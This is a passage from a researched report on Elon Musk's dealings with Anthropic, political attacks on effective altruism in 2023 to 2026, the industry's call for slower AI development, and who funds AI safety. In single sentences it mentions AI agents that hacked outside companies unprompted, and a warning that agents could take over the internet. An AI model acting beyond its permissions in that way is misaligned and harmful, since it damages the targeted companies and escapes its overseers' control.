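- **February 12:** Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. Musk claimed that its AI hated white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* (2026) reprints the post, in which he gave no example.
- **February 23:** Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's outputs to train their own models. Musk answered that Anthropic was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to StartupTalky's *Pentagon Summons Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Amid Elon Musk’s Sharp Criticism* (2026).
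- **February 27:** Musk wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) traces this to an old version of Claude's principles, which had encouraged "consideration of non-Western perspectives".

Musk's charge about training data was the best supported. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, which he exaggerated as "multi-billion dollar settlements".

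In these posts, Musk objected to what he saw as political bias in Anthropic's model, to the company's use of other people's work and to its treatment of xAI. None of the posts attacked Anthropic for its connections to effective altruism, although its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that same week, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a post that the EA Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces. Musk took the government's side but gave a different reason. xAI, like OpenAI and Google, had a contract to supply AI to the military.

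### The landlord

On May 6, 2026, while his suit against OpenAI was still before the jury, Musk leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre he had built to train xAI's chatbot Grok. It held more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. SpaceX had acquired xAI that February, so Anthropic would pay its rent to SpaceX.

Both sides needed the deal. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but Dario Amodei said its business had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, and the company had to limit how much its customers could use. Musk had spare capacity because Grok had too few users to fill the data centre. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and that leasing the centre turned an idle asset into income and saved the company from a large write-down. The deal also strengthened OpenAI's main competitor.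 Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, quotes analysts who thought the deal had little to do with Anthropic itself and much to do with the coming share sale.

Musk gave a more personal explanation, saying that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic, that they cared a great deal about doing the right thing, and that "No one set off my evil detector." The company's known principles had not changed enough since February to explain his change of view, so the business reasons are more convincing.

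Musk did attach one condition that sounded like his old warnings, writing that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause. If it does, it might serve as an outside check on a leading AI company, which many people in AI safety want. But Musk, who would decide what counts as harm, also runs a competitor.

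In July 2026, an X user remarked that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting off its computers. Musk replied, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," called it the current leader in AI, and promised never to cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, July 9, 2026). He was referring to his September 2025 prediction that Anthropic could not win. He praised its models but did not take back what he had said about bias or stolen data.

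The deal was also larger than it first appeared. An analyst quoted by Roytburg in May expected it to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* (2026) puts Anthropic's rent at about $15 billion a year through 2029. That is about $1.25 billion a month, more than thirty times what Musk gave OpenAI in total.

In November Anthropic's filings with the US financial regulator revealed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary by 2029, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Anthropic may spend much less, since the agreements can be reduced or cancelled under certain conditions. The original lease, at $1.25 billion a month, would cost about $55 billion by the end of 2029, so the $120.5 billion presumably includes computing capacity beyond Colossus 1.

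## Effective altruism as a target in American politics, 2023–2026

Musk did not mention effective altruism when he attacked Anthropic in early 2026, but by then others had been using the movement's name as an accusation for more than two years.

### The accelerationists

Effective altruism's loudest early opponents in Silicon Valley called themselves effective accelerationists, or "e/acc", a parody of the movement's name. They began in 2022 as a half-joking circle of mostly anonymous Twitter accounts. Their best-known member posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He and his followers believed that technology and free markets had made people richer and healthier, that AI would do the same much faster, and that central control of AI was more to be feared than AI itself.

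In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. By the same reasoning, an effective altruist could calculate that if AI would save a million lives a year, a five-year pause would lead to five million deaths. Bostrom's answer, that extinction would be far worse than a delay, does not persuade someone who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction, as most accelerationists did.

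### The fellows in Congress

Three days before Andreessen's manifesto, Politico published an article that gave the movement's opponents more material for criticism. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found Open Philanthropy-funded staff in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen to investigate AI.

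The remaining claims were inferences. Bordelon wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on an AI apocalypse, and that this focus might crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, went further and argued that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers because a few large companies in its own network could cope with licensing and smaller ones could not.

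Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation and Horizon were separate. The New American, a right-wing magazine, quotes him as saying that Horizon's founders had at first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could launch their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

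Levine's reply does not settle much, because a foundation can influence policy by paying for twelve people to work on AI without choosing any of them. But Washington has many such fellowships, including some that scientific societies pay for, and the officials who take on a fellow can ignore the fellow's advice. Raji may well have been right about who would profit from licensing, but that does not show why Open Philanthropy funded the fellows. Some activists had a related complaint. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence inside the AI companies. If she is right, the movement's closeness to the companies did affect what it funded, though not in the way Raji described.

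Other outlets retold the story in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon had publicly announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies and congressional offices. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted that announcement and described the funder as "left-wing billionaire-backed". The New American described the network as having "tentacles".

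### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and a host of the podcast *All-In*, brought the accusation into the White House as the president's adviser on AI, or "AI czar", during the first year of Trump's second term. Scribner reports that Sacks accuses organisations linked to effective altruism of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that weakens the United States against its competitors by pushing for tougher regulation. He includes former Biden officials in this group, and says that companies like Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that will hurt their rivals. In *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) quotes him describing the final aim as "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions".

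This is close to Raji's argument about licensing, though she wanted Washington to pay more attention to other harms from AI, while Sacks wants fewer rules. Economists have long known that established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. But the best-known bill sponsored by the movement's grantees, California's SB 1047, would not have applied to small companies, and OpenAI opposed it.

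The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks's extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. Having an interest in how AI is regulated does not make Sacks's argument or Anthropic's warnings false.

Sacks kept his influence after leaving the job. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed White House officials enough that they considered checking the most advanced models before release. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI. That same month the Breitbart columnist John Nolte wrote that the real existential risk was letting effective altruists reach their "sinister globalist goal".

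### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was the first cabinet member to mention the movement by name. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without a human decision. On February 27 Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. He accused it of using the rhetoric of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and mocked its "defective altruism".

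Hegseth had a serious argument that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. But that argument would apply equally to a supplier with no connection to effective altruism. Anthropic's two restrictions do not depend on the movement's philosophy either. Civil liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for decades, and arms control campaigners have long wanted limits on autonomous weapons. By blaming effective altruism, Hegseth could present a contract dispute as an attack by ideologues.

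Effective altruists disagreed about whether to be pleased. In the EA Forum thread *Department of War*, one said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another asked whether that pride came from taking the right stance and losing, which they called virtue signalling.

### September 2026

By September 9, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone by 2030. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) complained that he had not explained what anyone should do about it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that day that OpenAI was also asking for a slower race.

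On Saturday, September 12, the heads of the leading AI companies joined in within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", at 10 a.m. He warned that AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later, Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

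Amodei promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops at Anthropic so that they could watch its safety work from inside. He also wanted the leading companies to agree on common standards, with the government's help, and then wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out the possible agreements, which he ranked from easiest to hardest:

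1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. Tests before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body
3. A speed limit on AI that builds improved versions of itself
4. A substantial slowdown of all AI development, or even a pause

He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but still left each country with a deterrent. Altman said progress would remain rapid under such a plan, though slower than it could have been.

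Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

Chip stocks fell sharply, and on Monday Trump responded with a barrage of posts, which Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Trump blamed a "sick conspiracy" and put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He then telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over a speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

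Early that week the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, posted its slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" with a photograph of Trump raising his fist. The post appeared on the account of the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. He told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, Hallas (2026) reported on September 16 in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The next day, Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. On September 19, Trump promised not to hinder the industry in any way and announced an "AI Force", but did not make clear what it would be.

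### The memo

More detail about the campaign emerged on September 24, when Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* on a memo they had obtained. It had begun circulating in the White House that week, and its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The memo described effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and discussed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. If it began circulating only that week, it cannot have inspired the Department of War's slogan, which appeared a week earlier.

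The writer accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". This misstates the rule of impartiality, which gives a foreigner's life the same weight as a citizen's. But a donor who follows that rule will send most of the money abroad, because saving a life costs less there. Someone who believes that people owe more to their own country has a real disagreement with the movement, which the memo's exaggeration obscures.

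The memo also named Dario Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. He was an early supporter, the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, but he did not found the movement. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, have understated the company's ties to it. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for Claude and was the 67th person to sign the pledge, told Wired that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

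Trump's allies also considered Amodei an easy target. Months earlier, Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting with the president. White House officials advised against it because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried, the only effective altruist many Americans had heard of. Netflix had already ordered an eight-part drama about him and Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm. The show's title, *The Altruists*, ties the movement's name to the fraud.

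### Musk's part

No known source shows Musk taking part in the September campaign against effective altruism. He posts so much on X that he may have commented on it, but he sided with Amodei on the main question. Curi and Caputo list him with Altman and Hassabis among the executives who wanted a slowdown.

Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls of this kind, but Musk signed FLI's pause letter in 2023. His position in September was therefore less surprising than it seemed. It also suited his business, because a slowdown gives the companies behind the leader time to catch up, and in July he had described Anthropic as the leader in AI. Anthropic was also paying SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month in rent.

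### The administration's case

The administration's best argument is that if AI will decide which country is richest and best armed, and if China will not slow down, then American restraint gives China the lead. Amodei accepts much of this. In his essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, and that anything more would create "significant national security risk". But he thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage and make AI much safer, while Sacks and his allies think rivals would use any delay to catch up.

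Outsiders share some of this scepticism. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" at present. But the effective altruists in Washington tend to side with national security hawks in favour of restricting exports of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's report on the Horizon fellows.

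The argument about China does not depend on Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax. That claim is much weaker, because AI agents had already hacked outside companies that year without anyone telling them to.

The administration's supporters also object to the influence of a few donors. Few voters have heard of Dustin Moskovitz or Cari Tuna, and it is reasonable to worry when one couple funds researchers, campaign groups and congressional staff on the same side of an argument. The accelerationists have powerful backers too. Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg sit on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. Sacks has also endorsed an operation that planned to spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections, partly to punish candidates who favoured tougher rules.

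Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of the most powerful companies, all in one country, agree on how fast the technology should advance. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver to allow this. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, a fair question about businesses planning to sell shares to the public.

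Anthropic and OpenAI have partly met Sacks's dare. Amodei said Anthropic would let evaluators in without waiting for the law, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had this access. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had already warned that companies would control such arrangements until they published firm commitments. Letting evaluators in also does not require the companies to slow down.

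### Replies and polls

On October 20, Peter Singer answered the government by contrasting the 340,000 lives that donations through GiveWell should save with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He dismissed the attacks as bad faith, but also wrote that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. Sacks also thinks the movement is behind the warnings.

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who works on AI policy, argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, because many people now join it out of concern about AI and have no interest in effective altruism. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on specific problems such as cybersecurity and chip smuggling, and only one wing of the field thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity. Olvera suspects that some people in that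 wing privately believe the risk is smaller and exaggerate their certainty to make others act. This account is based on one person's acquaintances, but it fits the 2023 interviews with signers of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse.

The polls were not encouraging for the administration. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico survey in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. Their article appeared nine days into the campaign, when people were also reacting to Coxon's warning and to news of the hacks, so the campaign's effect is hard to isolate. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two thirds of respondents were concerned about the rate of AI development. People who fear AI may still have a low opinion of effective altruism, or none at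 all.

The movement may have been a convenient target because of its membership. Nolan and Forlini note that 70% of its members lean left and that most are young, white, male and highly educated, so politicians can easily portray them as an out-of-touch elite. If voters came to see the danger of AI as a concern of such people, they might take it less seriously. Basu found that people inside the AI companies feared this, with warnings about catastrophe becoming "coded as anti-Trump politics". Still, senators from both parties were proposing forms of oversight.

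Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local contests. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits again on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The attacks on effective altruism also continued, and on December 6 the conservative site Townhall published the column *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026).

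### Attacks from the left

Writers in left-wing magazines criticized both sides. In The Nation, Futrelle mocked Trump's posts but thought effective altruism's excesses were far worse than its gloom about AI. In The New Republic, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the most detailed case. Its writer, Jacob Davis, finds it hard to deny that bed nets are a better use of money than many other charities. He objects that the movement now spends more on AI safety than on global health, and that much of this money pays for conferences, fellowships and think tanks for effective altruists. He mentions that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, recently hired Ellison after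 her fraud conviction.

Davis also uses the movement's own tests against it. He argues that AI safety is no longer neglected when Anthropic is going public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and that it is not tractable because nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe. The first point is weaker than it looks, since investors are mainly paying for Anthropic's products, not for research on controlling them. Davis's partial answer is that much safety research has also made AI models more capable. Training with human feedback, for example, made chatbots far more useful. If a safety grant also speeds up the technology, a donor cannot simply count it as money spent on reducing the danger.

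Sacks thinks the movement wants to hold the AI industry back, whereas Davis thinks it has become part of the industry. Both can cite the movement's funders, who have paid for campaigns to regulate AI companies and have also invested in Anthropic.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Max Tegmark of FLI, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

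The Center's attack on Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Center had relied on money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. If he or his foundation directed both organisations, the Center would probably not have attacked Anthropic while the company was selling shares to the public.

The statement was more than a quarrel among effective altruists, however. Some accelerationists signed it, presumably not because they wanted stricter safety rules. Hendrycks, the Center's director, rejects the effective altruist label and has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. People who disagree about Anthropic may also still want the same laws, and Sacks objects mostly to their campaign for those laws.

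## Who has paid for AI safety, and how much

A few people who made fortunes in technology have given most of the charitable money for AI safety, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given the most. Nobody keeps an official total. Grant databases, tax filings and funders' announcements each cover part of the spending, for different years and under different definitions, so adding up the amounts below would not give an accurate total.

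| Donor | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2017–2024 | $336 million | Grants that an outside analysis classed as AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving (the same organisation, renamed) | 2025 | about $400 million | Public grants from its AI fund and a smaller fund for catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | about $60 million | Money it directed for other donors |
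| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | 2025 | about $29 million | AI's 86% share of a $34 million round |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2025 | about $3 million | Small grants to individuals and new projects |
| Future of Life Institute (mainly Vitalik Buterin's gift) | 2024 | $17 million | Everything it spent |
| FTX Future Fund | February–June 2022 | $20 million | 76 AI grants and investments |
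| Elon Musk, to the Future of Life Institute | 2015 and 2021 | about $14 million | A $10 million pledge and a later gift from his foundation |
| Elon Musk, to OpenAI | from 2015 | about $38 million | General support for a laboratory that builds AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026, expected | about $250 million | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| AI companies | – | unknown | Their own safety staff and computing |
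| Governments | – | no comparable total | Research grants, testing and standards |

The first figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, which took it from an analysis on LessWrong. For Tallinn's fund, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of 89 organisations to one or two causes based on its website, though someone else could reasonably sort them differently.

In 2025 Coefficient, Longview, Tallinn's fund and half a dozen smaller funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety, though this total counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives less than it used to. Its parent organisation is shifting its focus to a new fund with full-time staff, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative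 AI Fund*.

### What counts as AI safety

The gifts to OpenAI are the hardest to classify. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million starting in 2017, the first year covered by the $336 million total. If that grant counts as AI safety, Musk's $38 million should count too, because both paid for the same laboratory's general work. If neither counts, Musk's known giving to AI safety falls to about $14 million.

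Individual grants can also be hard to classify. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for alignment research at the nonprofit FAR AI, which fits any definition of AI safety. It also recommended about $2.1 million to New York University for a test of how well AI agents carry out cyber operations, and $517,693 for a Cambridge-led test of how well they do data science. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but developers can also use them as targets. A further $23.2 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism to build the movement, some of whose members will go on to work on AI. That grant counts as AI safety funding only if one includes such indirect support.

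A count of donations misses a large part of the field, and AI companies' own spending on safety may be the largest omission. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that some people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company. If a company employed 100 such people at $2 million each, it would spend $200 million on their pay alone, more than the $157 million Coefficient gave to technical AI safety research in 2025. The 100 people are a guess, and a company's safety team may also spend much of its time making products more reliable for customers.

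Government spending on AI safety is difficult to separate from other spending because an official who tests AI models for security flaws may be working on catastrophic risk, ordinary crime and consumer protection at once.

### AI beside global health

Between 2017 and 2024, AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy gave away. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all causes, over 50% more than the year before. Its technical safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Berger explains that more capable models had made safety experiments more useful, so the field now lacked money and people rather than promising ideas.

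In Jacobin, Davis counts nearly $490 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient for long-term and existential risks, most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. The public grants database Davis used lists about $840 million in total, at least $160 million less than Coefficient says it directed.

| Coefficient Giving | All causes | AI safety | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|
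| 2017–2024 | $2.8 billion | $336 million (12%) | Over $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, over about a decade |
| 2025, public grants | about $840 million | about $400 million (48%) | about $150 million (18%) |
| 2026, announced | no final total | no final total | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations |

AI's share of the full 2025 total was between about 40%, if none of the missing grants were for AI, and about 56%, if all of them were. In either case, AI received far more than global health that year.

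There is some evidence that health programmes lost money, at least for a while, although AI's larger share does not prove this, since Coefficient's whole budget was growing. In 2023 Open Philanthropy made its standard for health grants stricter. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives three reasons: Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen, it had found better opportunities, and it had shifted money between parts of its portfolio. The third reason suggests that other causes displaced some health funding, though the announcement does not say how much of the shifted money went to AI. Open Philanthropy promised GiveWell's programmes $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year.

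In December 2025 Coefficient set aside $175 million of its 2026 giving for GiveWell's recommendations, and in July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion. The original sum was a little over 10% of what Coefficient planned to give that year, which implies a budget of around $1.6 billion. If the rest of the plan stayed the same, GiveWell's recommendations would now receive about two fifths of a total of around $2.4 billion.

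GiveWell expects its grants from all donors to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). To find enough good programmes, it has expanded its research team from 38 people to 79 over two years. It has also lowered the standard a programme must meet from eight times its benchmark to six times, and estimates that this will allow about $90 million in extra grants in 2026.

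Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Coefficient expects much more money for global health in the coming years from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and other donors, so it makes sense to spend more now, while cheap ways to save lives still lack funding. Coefficient used to require a health grant to save a year of healthy life for about $50 and now accepts $100.

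AI is part of the reason for the surge. Coefficient thinks transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that fewer people will need health aid later, so it makes sense to spend the aid money sooner. Much of the wealth Coefficient expects to draw on also depends on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". It does not name them, but they may well include AI shares, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The AI boom may therefore be funding some of the health aid, such as mosquito nets, that critics accuse AI safety of crowding out.

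Coefficient's calculations can't settle whether $1 million does more good in AI safety or in malaria prevention. Berger says only that it tries to equalise returns within causes and "sometimes across" them. Estimates for AI safety are rougher than those for global health, which themselves vary widely. When researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient assessed the same sets of grants in 2025, they agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's estimates for its own grants, which include policy campaigns and scientific research, were about three times as high as GiveWell's. After giving both sides equal weight and correcting its assumptions about health benefits, Coefficient decided that GiveWell's programmes were 44% better than it had thought.

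### Where Musk's foundation sends its money

Musk gave a total of about $52 million to the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI, roughly what Coefficient's AI programme spent every seven weeks in 2025. His gifts mattered more in the field's early years.

Musk's known gifts to AI safety and OpenAI are also small beside his own charitable money. The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026) ranks the Musk Foundation, with $14.7 billion, as the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States. Its 33-word website lists AI safety among its causes. In 2024 the foundation paid out $474 million, its highest annual total. Musk's gifts to AI safety and OpenAI, made over more than a decade, together equal about 11% of that year's payments and 0.4% of the foundation's assets.

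Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026) uses tax returns to show where the 2024 money went. About $370 million, or 78%, went to The Foundation, a nonprofit that operates a school in Bastrop, Texas, and is run by Musk's family office. Another $35 million went to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend later which charities should receive the money. The two payments made up 85% of the year's total.

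The Foundation has spent little of its money on education so far, and still holds most of the Musk Foundation's largest gift as Tesla stock. Its tax return shows that in the year to June 2025 it received Tesla shares worth $407.3 million, sold none of them and spent $767,579. It may be saving for a university, which Musk has said he wants to add.

Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*, reports that the Musk Foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, while its assets grew to about $16 billion. More than $310 million went to The Foundation again, and $20 million went to a donor-advised fund. Tronco names no AI safety group among the large recipients. The gift closest in spirit to effective altruism was $5.9 million for Slingshot Memphis, which measures how well local programmes reduce poverty in Memphis, where Musk's AI company has its data centres.

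American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year. For Musk's foundation, 5% of $14.7 billion in assets would be around $735 million, well above the $474 million it paid in 2024. The legal calculation is more complicated, and a foundation can make up a shortfall the following year, so these figures alone do not show that it broke the rule. The foundation had missed the minimum in earlier years.

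Musk says in his defence that giving money away well is very difficult, and that his companies do more for humanity than charity could. Electric cars have probably cut some pollution, and he may sincerely see his AI company in the same way. The difficulty of giving is a weaker excuse, because GiveWell expects to find uses for about $1 billion in 2026 and says the needs still far exceed its funds. If Musk distrusts charities, he could pay for research at universities, as he did in 2015.

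### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's employees may soon have more money to give away than all of AI safety's existing donors. On November 18, 2026, the company sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, nearly 150 times what donors gave to the field in 2025, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts a car ride that Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei shared as doctoral students. Kaplan remembers that they spent it discussing how to find the charitable causes that do the most good.

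*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the promised money and its conditions. The largest part already promised in shares is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns and has given 846.8 million Anthropic shares. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic adds three for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. About half of the staff take part. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of this match, which The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes as a large non-cash expense in Anthropic's accounts. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares.

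TechCrunch estimated on November 19 that everything except the co-founders' pledge was worth about $156 billion, at $95 a share. Four days later the shares closed at $87.64, which made the same shares worth about $144 billion.

| Source | Shares | Value at $87.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 million | $21 billion |
| Anthropic's match | about 558 million | $49 billion |
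| **Total without the co-founders** | **about 1.65 billion** | **$144 billion** |
| Co-founders' 80% pledge | about 1.35 billion | $118 billion |

The share counts in the employee and match rows are TechCrunch's estimates divided by $95. The co-founders' share count is the Associated Press's $112 billion divided by the $83 sale price.

None of this is cash yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Employees' shares may then stay in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on. The co-founders' pledge is the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not decided whom to give to or when. Estimates of its value have also changed a great deal. Less than a month before the sale,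 *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at about two thirds of the later figure.

How much might reach AI safety? A rough estimate can start with the $70 billion in employees' pledges and the match, leaving out the Public Benefit Fund, which has no timetable for its grants, and the co-founders. It needs three assumptions:

- The share price stays near $88.
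- Donors pay out 5% a year, the usual minimum for private foundations.
- A fifth of the money goes to AI safety.

If donors pay out 5% of the $70 billion each year and a fifth of that goes to AI safety, the field would get $700 million a year, 75% more than Coefficient gave it in 2025. The figure falls to $350 million if the share price halves, or to $140 million if donors pay out only 1% a year. It rises to $1.75 billion if half of the money goes to AI safety. On the original assumptions, the co-founders would add about $1.2 billion a year if they keep their promise.

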